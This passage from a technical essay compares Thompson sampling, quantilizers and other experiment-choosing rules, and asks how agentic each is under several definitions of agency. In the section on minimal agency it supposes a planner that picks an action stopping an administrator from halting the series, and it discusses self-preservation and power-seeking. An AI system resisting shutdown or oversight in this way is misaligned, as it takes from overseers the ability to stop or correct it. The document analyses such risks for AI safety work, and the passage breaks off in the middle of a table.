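In the form that Kobiela and Gutmann use, the rule takes the action with the lowest Ψ. Because the regret is squared, an action with twice the regret must provide four times the information to be equally attractive. In the clinic, each cause has a different best treatment, so information about the cause is also information about the best treatment:

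| Experiment | Expected regret | Information gain (bits) | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.36 | 1.03 |
| D | 0.27 | 0 | infinite |
| E | 0.87 | 1.49 | 0.51 |

The rule chooses A for the first patient, as does the best plan for two patients. It rejects D, which has low regret but provides no information, and E, which provides the most information but has too much regret. If 30 per cent of patients recovered without treatment, a patient who only received the test would have a payoff of 0.3. The regret of E would then fall to 0.57 and its ratio to 0.22, so the rule would run the test, though Thompson sampling still never would.

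The repair adds an explicit information objective, which requires calculating the expected information gain of every option. With a trained predictor, that calculation needs joint predictions. The rule chooses by minimizing a number, so it no longer requires a random draw. It still optimizes only one step ahead, so in a very long series it may skip a test that sacrifices reward now, even though a planner would run it immediately.

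Thompson sampling also balances regret against information, but only implicitly. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that regret bounds show the method works but don't identify the trade-off that guides it. The paper looks for it by restating the long-term problem in a form that does not change from step to step.

Simulations of experiments on people suggest that explicitly balancing learning against reward helps more in harder settings. *Active Inference with People* (2026) compares Thompson sampling with active inference, which scores an action partly by its expected information gain, for 5, 10 and 30 treatments. In the simpler of two set-ups, the two methods had similar average regret, but active inference was slower to find a good treatment to recommend when there were many. In the harder set-up, each result carried less information, and the amount depended on the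 context as well as the treatment. Active inference then did better on both measures, given a suitable prior, probably because it takes the context into account when it estimates what a treatment would reveal.

### Telling the best option from the runner-up

Thompson sampling has another weakness when the aim is to identify the best option with high confidence. As one option becomes more likely to be the best, the rule tries the others less often. This is good for reward, but the remaining uncertainty is often about one of the options it now rarely tries.

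Suppose two treatments work independently of each other, and the first is better with probability 0.99. Thompson sampling gives the second treatment to one patient in a hundred. If settling the question takes 50 more trials of the second treatment, the experiment will need about 5,000 more patients. It will need even more if the results go against the second treatment, because the share of patients who receive it then falls further.

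Russo's *top-two Thompson sampling*, as Kobiela and Gutmann describe it, changes the rule as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis and find its best action, as before.
2. With a fixed probability, such as one half, take that action.
3. Otherwise, keep drawing hypotheses until one has a different best action, and take that action instead.

When the probability is fixed at one half, each of the two treatments gets half the patients, so the 50 trials take about 100 patients. In the clinic, after a success with A, the top-two rule gives the next patient A with a probability of about 0.50, B with about 0.30, or C with about 0.20. Ordinary Thompson sampling would give A nine times in ten.

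This rule adds only a second draw and the probability of using it, and it doesn't require calculating information gain. It still chooses only actions that are best under some hypothesis, so it never runs E. It also keeps giving many patients a treatment that is probably worse, however long the series lasts. To stop this, a clinic would have to switch to another rule once it was confident enough about which treatment is better.

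The method does not carry over directly to continuous settings. Kobiela and Gutmann note that two draws from a continuous range almost never give exactly the same action, so the second may differ from the first by a meaninglessly small amount. Testing it would then not help rule out a serious alternative. This is one reason they score Thompson samples by information gain.

### Molecules, proteins and text

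*Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (Chaudhry, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, is the largest recent comparison. It uses 61 tasks on proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. The tasks come from established experimental benchmarks, so a program can look up each result instead of waiting for a laboratory. A large model trained on biological or chemical data turns each candidate into a list of numbers. A smaller model, the surrogate, learns to predict results from those numbers and estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. Thompson sampling then uses the surrogate to choose the next candidates.

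Neural surrogates with Thompson sampling consistently beat Gaussian processes, the traditional choice of surrogate, which assume that similar candidates give similar results. Ensembles of small networks were among the best surrogates, and a network picked at random from the ensemble can serve as the drawn hypothesis. The method also beat a language model that predicted results from examples in its prompt, and a diffusion model guided towards good candidates. The abstract gives this ranking but not the size of the differences.

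These results support the whole combination more than Thompson sampling itself. A neural surrogate may win because it predicts better, regardless of the rule that chooses experiments from its predictions. The baseline also matters. *What Actually Matters for Materials Discovery* reports that Gaussian processes with default starting values hardly do better than random choice, so beating one is impressive only if somebody has tuned it. *Sequential Design of Genetic Circuits* fitted its Gaussian process to 100 simulated response curves before the comparison.

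Chaudhry and colleagues also found that small batches reached good candidates sooner than large ones for the same total number of experiments. This is expected, because every choice in a batch must be made before any of its results arrive. Thompson sampling is popular for batches because independent draws vary without any added step, but they can also repeat. If the clinic treats two patients at once, two independent draws include the right treatment with probability 0.60. Taking the two most probable treatments, A and B, raises this to 0.80.

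*Batched Bayesian optimization by maximizing the probability of including the optimum* (2024) turns that idea into a method that was competitive with the best existing methods in tests on large chemical libraries. *Standard Acquisition Is Sufficient for Asynchronous Bayesian Optimization* disputes the common assumption that experiments running in parallel need a special method to keep them different. Random draws are convenient for filling a batch but may not be necessary.

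Language models can also do the sampling. In *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) train a model so that its probability of generating a candidate approaches the probability that the candidate is the best. This avoids a search over all candidates, which would be impossible for proteins because there are more sequences of 100 amino acids than atoms in the observable universe.

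Their method fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, which gives each candidate x an expected payoff μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). It then adjusts the language model's probabilities π(x) to increase the average, over the candidates it generates, of

μ(x) + σ(x) × √(−2 ln π(x)).

The second term is a bonus for candidates that are uncertain and that the model rarely generates. The bonus is about 1.2σ for a candidate generated with probability 0.5, and about 3.0σ for one generated with probability 0.01. A candidate with no uncertainty gets no bonus, however rare it is. The entropy bonus of the previous section, by contrast, rewards randomness even when there is nothing to learn.

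Menet and colleagues tested models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: improving the answer to a customer's question, finding heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits. Computer programs calculated all the payoffs. Over 25 repetitions, the method found better candidates in the same number of trials than seven alternatives, including reinforcement learning with and without an entropy bonus, two evolutionary methods, and Thompson sampling from a fixed pool of 1,000 generated candidates. Sampling from the fixed pool made quick progress early on but could never find anything better than the pool's best candidate.

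Another alternative was to ask a language model to do Thompson sampling using only a list of earlier candidates and their scores in its prompt. This did much worse, which fits the earlier evidence that language models explore poorly when they are merely asked to.

Much of the success depended on what the language model had already learned. When Menet and colleagues left the number of quantum bits out of the prompt, the results were much worse, and a model that started from uniform probabilities produced no valid code. Training too quickly also worsened the results, because the model lost its earlier knowledge.

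The fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, with the same kind of update that developers use to train chatbots. The rewards depend on a Gaussian process fitted to experimental results, so although the finished model only samples, its training strengthens choices according to the results of earlier experiments. By contrast, the generator that Bengio and colleagues propose gets its scores before anyone runs the experiment.

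Drawing ideas from a language model without such training is not Thompson sampling. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) compare such draws with a guided search. Their system proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, writes code to test it, and analyses the result. They gave each method 500 attempts on each of 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics. One method drew every hypothesis independently. Another proposed each hypothesis after seeing up to 100 earlier ones. Several others organized the hypotheses in a tree and chose which branch to extend.

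The search rewarded surprising discoveries, meaning those that moved the language model's estimated belief in a hypothesis from one side of 50 per cent to the other. To estimate that belief, the system repeatedly asked the model whether the hypothesis was true, before and after each analysis, and took the share of positive answers. The best tree search balanced branches that had produced surprises against branches it had rarely tried. It found between 5 and 29 per cent more surprising results than its competitors and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets. All the tree searches beat both methods without a tree, so seeing earlier results was not enough by itself to match them.

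These gains are modest, and the search optimized the same quantity that the comparison measured. As a more independent check, people with degrees in science and engineering judged the discoveries. They found about 67 per cent surprising when changes in belief guided the search, compared with 11 to 21 per cent when the system instead asked the model directly how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was. The measure that guides a search therefore seems to matter more than the search method. All of these experiments were analyses of existing data, which cost little and could be repeated at will.

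### Goals other than payoff

Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Myopic Bayesian Design of Experiments via Posterior Sampling and Probabilistic Programming*, show that sampling can serve goals other than payoff. The user supplies a *penalty function*, which takes a hypothesis and a set of data and returns a number between 0 and 1. The number states how far the data fall short of the goal if the hypothesis is true. To choose an experiment, the algorithm follows these steps:

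1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior.
2. For each available experiment, predict the possible outcomes under the drawn hypothesis, and add each outcome to the data collected so far.
3. Average the penalty over these outcomes, still treating the drawn hypothesis as true.
4. Run the experiment with the lowest average penalty, then update the posterior.

Suppose the clinic wants to know the cause, and sets the penalty to 1 minus the true cause's probability given the data. If the algorithm draws h1, treatment A has a 0.9 chance of success under that hypothesis. A success would raise the probability of h1 to 0.9, and a failure would lower it to 0.1, so the average penalty for A is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The penalty is 0.5 for D, which leaves the probability of h1 at 0.5, and 0 for the test, E. E also has a penalty of 0 under h2 and h3, so the algorithm runs the test on the first patient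 whichever hypothesis it draws.

Using information gain directly as the payoff in Thompson sampling would give every experiment a value of zero, as the previous section showed. The penalty function avoids this because the algorithm assumes the drawn hypothesis is true when it predicts the outcome, but scores the result by what someone who had seen only the data would conclude. In effect, it looks for the experiment that would best convince such a person if the hypothesis were true.

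The penalty can also combine goals. In one of the four tests, a chemist wants to learn how the viscosity and solvation energy of a battery electrolyte depend on its composition and temperature, and to find the composition and temperature with the highest conductivity. A single experiment measures all three properties, so running a separate series for each would waste money. The penalty is a weighted sum of the errors in the first two and the shortfall in the third. The user sets the weights, which influence which experiments the algorithm chooses.

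The other tests involved a curve with unknown parameters, a surface with 16 unknown coefficients, and the estimation of three cosmological quantities from supernova data. Kandasamy and colleagues report that the method equalled or beat specialized methods where these existed, and was slightly worse than a one-step rule that was given the true hypothesis from the start. The electrolyte test had no specialized method, so random choice was the only realistic comparison. None of the tests included a multi-step planner.

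A proof partly fills this gap, but it needs conditions that rule out cases where one wrong choice spoils everything that follows. For example, one of two liquids may dissolve a unique sample and the other destroy it. If nobody knows which is which, any rule will destroy the sample half the time, and no later experiment can repair the damage. Kandasamy and colleagues consider three alternative conditions that exclude such cases: the penalty depends only on a limited number of recent experiments, a good choice can always make up part of the lost ground, or extra data never leave the experimenter worse off. Any one of these is enough to bound the method's regret against a one-step rule that knows the truth. In common models, that regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of experiments.

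One-step choices can compete with a full plan only if experiments also have diminishing returns. The formal condition, *adaptive submodularity*, requires that earlier data never makes an experiment more useful. More data must also lower the penalty on average. Repeated measurements of one quantity behave like this, since the tenth adds less than the first. Calibrating an instrument is a counterexample, because it reveals nothing about the sample by itself but makes the next measurement much more useful. A planner will calibrate first, but a one-step rule will skip calibration because it has no immediate benefit.

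If μ is 1 minus the penalty, the result for n experiments and any fraction γ below 1 is

average μ of the method after n experiments ≥ (1 − γ) × (average μ of the best plan after γn experiments) − B × √(K × Ψₙ / (2n)).

K is the number of possible experiments, B is a constant that depends on which of the three alternatives holds, and Ψₙ is the most that n experiments could reveal about the true hypothesis. With γ = ½, the method is at least half as good as the best plan with half as many experiments, minus the last term. For five possible experiments and three hypotheses, with B = 2, that term is still about 0.33 after 100 experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best plan knows the true hypothesis, so the standard is very demanding. The theorem mainly shows that planning matters most when some experiments are worth running only because of what they make possible later.

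### When the posterior is only approximate

Three of the four tests by Kandasamy and colleagues used an approximate posterior, as do most methods with neural networks. An approximation error that looks small can still cause large regret if it persists. The previous section's example was a choice between a certain payoff of 1 and a second action that yields either 2 every time or −2 every time. Suppose the probability that it yields 2 is only 0.05. Exact Thompson sampling first tries the second action after about 20 choices on average, which reveals its payoff, so the expected regret is at most 3.8, however long the series lasts.

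If an approximation rounds the probability of 0.05 down to zero, the rule never tries the second action and loses 1 per choice whenever that action is the better one. The expected regret is 0.05 per choice, or 50 over 1,000 choices. If the approximation instead keeps the probability at 0.05 even after a trial has shown that the second action's payoff is −2, the rule continues to select that action on about 5% of choices and loses an average of 0.15 per choice, or 150 over 1,000 choices.

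Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke proved in *Thompson Sampling and Approximate Inference* (2019) that, in general, a small error that doesn't shrink can make regret grow in proportion to the number of choices, because the rule explores too little or too much. For some kinds of error, a small amount of forced exploration restores good performance. In the example, a single forced trial of the second action corrects the first error, but further forced trials would not correct the second error.

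Menet and colleagues prove a bound for their own approximation that has a similar structure. Its first part grows slowly, as it does for exact Thompson sampling. The second part adds up, over all rounds, how far the language model's probabilities fall short of maximizing the training objective. If that shortfall stays constant, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, though actual losses may grow more slowly. The bound explains why they start from a model that generates good candidates and then change it slowly. They also increase the uncertainty of the Gaussian process beyond the value that fits the data best, because the fitted value can be too low and stop the search too early.

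Short series seem to tolerate approximation well. In the repressilator problem, Kobiela and Gutmann approximated Thompson sampling with two separately trained networks, and the average regrets on the fourth choice were 0.101 and 0.083, a difference that could be due to chance. But a constant error has little time to accumulate over four choices, and it would build up much more in a system that selected thousands of experiments.

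## How much agency the sampling rule has

Whether any of the rules compared so far turns a predictor into an agent depends on what "agent" means. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) list seven earlier characterisations in *Discovering Agents*, from systems that adapt to achieve an objective to "ways for the future to influence the past". Most are too loose to apply to a few lines of code, but three newer definitions are more useful.

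Five rules for the clinic make a good test of them. Uniform choice picks each of the five options with probability 0.2. A fixed habit gives every patient D. Thompson sampling uses cures as its payoff. The experiment generator samples in proportion to information gain. A long-horizon planner runs test E on the first patient and gives everyone else the matching treatment.

### LawZero's three components

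Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, say that agency rests on three pillars. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment over others and favour behaviour that leads to them. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning. Each is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

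The five rules choose from the same options, so they have the same affordances. They can also use the same predictor, although uniform choice and the fixed habit ignore it. The remaining component of agency is goal-directedness, which Fornasiere and colleagues define as preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to fit its data has no such preference, but one trained with double weight on one class does.

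Suppose someone edits the clinic's payoff function so that a failure counts as 1 and a cure as 0. Thompson sampling and the planner would then run E on every patient, because E never cures anyone. Uniform choice and the fixed habit would not change. Neither would the generator, because an experiment's information gain does not depend on which result counts as good. But the generator does have a preference of its own, for experiments that settle which hypothesis is true.

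That preference is hard to reconcile with LawZero's newer description of its system. In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. They write that the Scientist AI averages over both and has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world". But the experiment generator in the 2025 proposal is meant to resolve uncertainty in this way. The two descriptions are consistent only if the generator is part of the scaffold and not of the Scientist AI itself.

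*AI Safety* also places agency in an external scaffold that receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. Bengio and colleagues (2026) call the predictor "disinterested" because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They state that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using it inside an agentic system. On LawZero's terms, a clinic that runs Thompson sampling on top of a predictor has a somewhat agentic scaffold around a non-agentic core. The three pillars have no units, so we can't use them to measure how agentic the scaffold is.

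### Whether the choice would change

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right yields the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

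The change has to come before the system settles on its policy, and the system has to be able to find out about it. For example, if we move the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, we learn nothing about what the mouse was trying to do.

Suppose the clinic's supplier swaps the contents of A and B, and the predictor's forecasts account for the swap. Thompson sampling then gives A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.5, so it meets the definition of an agent. The planner and the generator also adapt to some changes in what their actions do. Uniform choice and the fixed habit never adapt. However, if a committee introduced the habit because D had the best average success rate, the committee and the habit together count as an agent. The committee would have picked something else if D had worked less well.

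Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats in the same way. A thermostat will not adapt if the heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is usually not an agent once its weights are frozen, but the policy together with its training process is. The same applies to any network trained in advance to choose experiments.

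Kenton and colleagues argue that only a system that adapts in this way is trying to influence a variable systematically, so the definition can also help identify what a rule is aiming at. If A's results are reversed, so that it succeeds one time in ten under h1 and nine times in ten under h2 and h3, its information gain is still 0.53 bits. The generator picks A as often as before, but Thompson sampling now gives D whenever it draws h1. If instead the cure rates stay the same but the laboratory can no longer read the result of E, the planner and the generator both stop choosing E, while Thompson sampling carries on as before. Even if the clinic were going to lose the record of every patient who received A, Thompson sampling would still give the next patient A with probability 0.5.

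By this test, Thompson sampling aims only at cures, the generator aims only at information, and the planner aims at information as a means to cures.

### A measure of goal-directedness

This test gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the answer can also depend on how someone draws the causal diagram. In the mouse example, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent if the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms, but finds none in an equivalent diagram without the labels.

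MacDermott and colleagues propose a continuous measure instead. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, compares two ways of predicting a system's choices. One way treats all n options as equally likely. The other assumes that the system pursues a payoff U with a certain level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, the second prediction is

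π_β(a) ∝ exp(β × average U of a).

With β = 0 this is uniform choice, and with a very large β it picks the best option almost every time. The score is the improvement in predictive accuracy over uniform choice:

MEG = max over β of [ average of log π_β(a) over the system's actual choices ] + log n.

The logarithms are natural, so the score is in nats. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. With n options, uniform choice scores 0 and a rule that always takes the uniquely best option scores log n. Doubling all the payoffs does not change the score, because the best-fitting β halves.

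A rule that always takes the uniquely worst option also scores log n, since β can be negative. A mouse that reliably avoids cheese is as predictable from the cheese's position as one that reliably finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a minus sign to rules that do worse than uniform choice. With that sign added, the five rules have the following scores for the first patient, where the maximum is log 5 = 1.61:

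| Rule | Score against this patient's average payoff | Score against information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 0 | 0 |
| Always D | 1.61 | −1.61 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| In proportion to information gain | −0.32 | 0.38 |
| Long-horizon planner (runs E) | −1.61 | 1.61 |

Thompson sampling scores only 0.05 because average payoffs predict its choices badly. The best fit, at β = 1.7, predicts D for 29 per cent of patients and E for 11 per cent, but Thompson sampling never chooses either. The generator scores 0.38 against its own objective. This rises to 0.94 if the designers sharpen the generator's scores by squaring them, and to 1.49 if they use the fourth power.

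Looking at one patient at a time makes the planner seem to be avoiding cures, since E is the one option that cures nobody. Measured against the total number of cures in the whole series, the planner scores the maximum of 1.61 for every patient, provided no other plan is equally good. The measure can only detect a long-term goal if it is applied to a long enough series of choices.

The fixed habit has the opposite problem, since it gets the full score although it is no more an agent than the rock in the pipe. The greedy rule also gives the first patient D and gets the same score. If the clinic knows that the cause is h1, however, the greedy rule switches to A and still scores 1.61, while the habit's score falls to 0.24. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the situations observed. They suggest that looking at behaviour under changed conditions,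 as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from accidental ones.

For the same reason, Thompson sampling does not always score 0.05. If the clinic had five more options that never cured anyone, Thompson sampling would choose exactly as before, but its score would rise to about 0.5 out of a possible 2.30, because avoiding useless options is evidence of pursuing cures. MacDermott and colleagues found a related effect in a simulated grid, where an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was three squares long, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. A laboratory usually has far more bad options than good ones, so Thompson sampling would probably score well above zero there.

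The score also changes as the clinic learns. Thompson sampling scores 0.96 for the second patient if the first recovered on A, and 0.09 if A failed. Once the clinic is certain of the cause, every draw returns the same hypothesis, and the score is the full 1.61.

### Inside or outside the system

These scores treat the draw as noise inside the system. Someone who knows the clinic's data but cannot see the draw sees the system choose A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the average payoffs do little to explain this pattern.

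Now suppose the draw is visible and counts as an input to the choice. The clinic gives A when the draw is h1, B when it is h2, and C when it is h3, and each is the uniquely best option under its hypothesis. Thompson sampling therefore scores the full 1.61 from the first patient on, measured against the payoff under the drawn hypothesis.

The score reaches its maximum only when the observer sees the draw and also calculates payoffs as if the drawn hypothesis were true, as the rule does. If the observer sees the draw but still averages the payoffs over the posterior, the score stays at 0.05, because the draw contains no information about what will cure the patient.

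MacDermott and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent receives an instruction as part of its input. A robot that fetches whatever its owner names looks aimless to anyone who can't hear the owner. To measure how goal-directed the robot is, we need a payoff that depends on the instruction. In Thompson sampling, the drawn hypothesis plays the role of the instruction, except that it is a belief about the world rather than a command.

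MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions if any payoff function is allowed. Thompson sampling is deterministic once the draw is known, so some payoff function must fit it perfectly. A perverse rule that gave C under h1, A under h2 and B under h3 would also score 1.61 against a payoff function invented to fit it. Thompson sampling's score means more because the payoff function, the success rates in the clinic's table, was fixed before anyone looked at the choices.

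The appropriate score depends on the question. If the goal is to predict what the clinic will do next, the random number generator counts as part of the clinic, and the low score is correct. If the goal is to find the component that optimizes, the score should apply to the code that takes a hypothesis and returns the best action under it, and that code is a maximizer. The second view seems more useful for safety, because each patient receives one treatment, and a search for the maximum selects it, whatever the other draws might have been.

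### The case for minimal agency

The argument that Thompson sampling involves very little agency can be set out in four premises:

1. It does nothing for the sake of later information.
2. It has no horizon.
3. It carries no goal from one draw to the next.
4. Beliefs and a stated payoff function, together with chance, fix every choice.

If all four are true, the conclusion would be that a choice can hardly be useful with any less agency than this.

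The clinic example supports the first premise. Thompson sampling skips a test that would settle which treatment is right, and its choice of treatment doesn't depend on whether anyone will record the result. But a system can reach a goal without taking steps that are useful only for later choices. The average regret of Thompson sampling falls towards zero, so late in a long series it gives nearly everyone the right treatment, as a planner would. If the worry is about a machine that reliably brings about whatever its payoff function rewards, Thompson sampling is such a machine because its regret is low.

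The best reply is that much of the danger lies in the means an agent adopts, such as the self-preservation and pursuit of power that worry Bengio and colleagues. For example, suppose the clinic has 100 patients, and there is a 10 per cent chance that an administrator will end the series after the first 50. A new option, F, cures nobody but stops the administrator from intervening. Once the clinic knows the cause, it cures an average of 0.87 patients per case, so a planner expects F to add 0.1 × 50 × 0.87 = 4.35 cures. F uses up one patient's treatment, which would yield less than one cure on average. The planner therefore chooses F, but Thompson sampling never does, because the payoff of F is 0 under every hypothesis. The reply works for steps like F, but it doesn't help if the payoff function itself rewards something harmful.

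The second premise is true only of the one-step rule. In problems with several steps, Thompson sampling draws a model of a whole environment and follows the best plan for it until the episode ends. If one episode covers all 100 patients and the drawn model includes the administrator, F may well be part of the best plan. Bengio and colleagues concede that their system poses the same risk when someone asks it for plans of action.

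MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the decisions are at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state of the world as towards that goal. The decision about F affects whether the last 50 patients are cured only by affecting whether the series continues, so a system that takes F for the sake of those patients will be at least as goal-directed towards keeping the series going as towards curing them.

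A defender can restrict the claim to episodes of one step, since the designer sets the length of an episode in the code. This restriction rules out F, but it also rules out useful sequences, such as calibrating an instrument before taking a measurement. Even when the rule makes only one choice, the search for the best action takes later effects into account if the payoff is survival after five years or the "action" is a protocol with 200 stages. The premise therefore also needs limits on how much a single action may contain and how late the payoff may be measured.

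The third premise is right about the draws. If the clinic draws h3 for one patient and h1 for the next, the second choice doesn't continue anything the first began. But the payoff function stays the same for every patient, and it is natural to call it a goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that goal-directedness requires a persistent state that keeps track of what the system values, which is one reason their predictor has no memory between queries. A Thompson sampling scaffold, by contrast, has a lasting payoff function and a growing record of results.

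They warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers, and adding new observations to the next query. A scaffold that asks which treatment is best, gives that treatment and records what happened does nearly the same.

So Thompson sampling has a goal, and the reply has to be that this kind of goal is less worrying. Suppose the clinic's managers plan to switch the payoff from cures to shorter hospital stays tomorrow. The change would reduce total cures, so a planner that maximizes them has a reason to prevent it. The one-step rule has no such reason, because tomorrow's payoff function doesn't affect the payoff of today's action. The goal can also be open to inspection. LawZero describes the Scientist AI as having "no hidden goals or preferences", and a payoff function written in the scaffold's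 code is at least not hidden. This part of the reply fails if the payoff function is encoded in a network's weights.

The fourth premise gives weaker support than it seems to, because it is equally true of a planner. As Bengio and colleagues note, decision theory usually defines a rational agent as one that has beliefs and preferences and chooses actions that maximize expected utility. Thompson sampling differs only in that it replaces all its beliefs with one drawn hypothesis, then looks for the maximum under that hypothesis. This hardly matters with five treatments. But with ten million candidate molecules, the program returns the one that scores highest, and if the payoff function allows some strange, unintended way to score well, the search is likely to find it.

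Each choice in Thompson sampling is the top result of a full search. The maximum differs from draw to draw, so over a series of choices no option receives all the weight unless it is best under nearly every hypothesis. But the draws agree more as evidence accumulates, and this variety eventually disappears. It therefore does not answer the objection. To involve less optimization, a rule would have to stop short of the maximum on each draw.

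### Minimal compared with what?

These objections don't rule out the narrower claim that one-step Thompson sampling, though it has a goal and maximizes, takes no action merely to improve its position later. Whether this is the least agency possible depends on which alternatives it is compared with.

Uniform choice has less agency under all three definitions. It still learns, since it runs E on one patient in five and so finds the cause by the fifth patient on average. But it never uses what it learns, so its cure rate stays at about 34 per cent. That would be unacceptable in a clinic but may be tolerable in a laboratory where people use the results. In the simulated protein problem of Kobiela and Gutmann, random experiments led to about twice the final regret of Thompson sampling. Some laboratories might accept that loss to have a chooser with no goal.

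The claim can therefore only be about rules that both learn and act on what they have learned. These include alternatives to Thompson sampling. For example, the clinic could choose uniformly for ten patients and then follow the greedy rule. It would have an 89 per cent chance of running E at least once, and its choices would have no goal in the first phase and the highest possible score in the second. The definitions don't determine whether this is more or less agentic than a rule whose score rises gradually from 0.05 to 1.61.

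Another alternative is to let a person choose. The predictor can only display the success probabilities of the five options, and a doctor reads them and decides. The agency then lies with the doctor, who wants to cure patients and so is an agent by any definition, but who can refuse for reasons that no payoff function includes and can be held responsible.

Bengio and colleagues point out that a system that only answers questions still influences the world through the people who act on its answers, so one may view it as an agent that acts indirectly. If the system lists the probability that each treatment is best, and a doctor picks one at random with those probabilities, the doctor is carrying out Thompson sampling by hand, and the rule is exactly as goal-directed as when a program follows it.

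The doctor's freedom also depends on the length of the list. Nobody can read ten million predictions, so a program would have to produce a shortlist. On the scale of MacDermott and colleagues, the maximum score is 16.1 nats for a choice from ten million options and 2.3 for a choice from ten. If a program cuts ten million molecules to ten, it accounts for the remaining 13.8 nats. The person making the final choice then contributes only a small part of the selection, and the decision rule that produced the shortlist matters almost as much as if it had made the whole choice.

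*Quantilizers* are the rule designed most directly to avoid the maximum. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motive with a system that has to win money on the stock market and pays no regard to whether it causes a crash. A system that maximizes expected utility can find such unintended solutions whenever its utility function leaves out something its operators care about. A quantilizer works as follows:

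1. Start with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the choices that competent people make.
2. Rank the actions by their payoff.
3. Keep only the best-ranked share q of the distribution.
4. Draw one action at random from what is left.

Suppose the clinic's doctors, on their own, would give A to 30 per cent of patients, B to 20 per cent, C to 10 per cent and D to 40 per cent. If q = 0.5 and the ranking is by average payoff, the quantilizer keeps all of D's 40 percentage points and 10 of A's 30. After rescaling, it gives D with probability 0.8 and A with probability 0.2.

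The trusted distribution is meant to limit how far the system can depart from normal behaviour. A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under that distribution. If the doctors would do something disastrous once in 10,000 cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does it at most once in 5,000, even if the payoff function mistakenly ranks that action first. With q at one in a million, the limit would allow the disastrous action every time, and the rule behaves roughly like generating a million ideas and picking the best. The value of q therefore plays much the same role as the exponent in the generator's sampling.

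The quantilizer is more goal-directed than Thompson sampling on the measure used above. It scores 1.08 against the average payoff, compared with 0.05 for Thompson sampling, because it ranks the options by that payoff. But unlike the quantilizer, Thompson sampling has no limit on unusual actions. It can give half the patients a treatment that no doctor has ever tried, if half of its draws favour that treatment. A low score for goal-directedness therefore doesn't imply a limit on unusual actions, and a designer may care more about the limit.

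The limit is a drawback for science because the most useful experiment may be one that nobody has thought of, and a quantilizer cannot choose an action that has zero probability in the trusted distribution. In this example, the doctors never run E, so the quantilizer never runs it either.

The clinic could combine the two rules by drawing a hypothesis, as in Thompson sampling, and then quantilizing under it instead of taking the best action. If it draws h1, the best half of the doctors' distribution consists of A's 30 per cent and 20 of D's 40 per cent, so it gives A with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4. Averaged over all three hypotheses, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.30, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.54. No treatment is more than twice as likely as it is among the doctors. The first patient's expected payoff is 0.53, compared with 0.41 for Thompson sampling. The clinic still learns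 about the cause, but more slowly, because more than half of its patients receive D.

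## The danger of acting on one hypothesis

A decision rule can have little agency and still be reckless. Suppose that, if the cause is h3, treatment A makes patients far more contagious, and that the clinic gives the resulting epidemic a payoff of −100. The clinic would notice the epidemic at once. Everything else in the table stays the same. The average payoff of A is now

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.5.

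A rule that takes the highest average payoff avoids A immediately. Thompson sampling still gives A to the first patient with probability 0.5, because it draws h1 half the time and A is the best treatment under h1. The cause is h3 with probability 0.2, so the chance of an epidemic is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent. A payoff of minus one million would not change this, because Thompson sampling's choices depend only on which treatment is best under each hypothesis.

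If the first patient receives A and no epidemic follows, the clinic can rule out h3 and the danger is over. If the first patient receives a different treatment, a later draw of h1 may still lead to an epidemic. The total risk of an epidemic is 14 per cent after two patients and about one in six over a long series.

| Rule | Chance that the first patient gets A | Chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
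| Greedy rule (gives D) | 0 | 0 |
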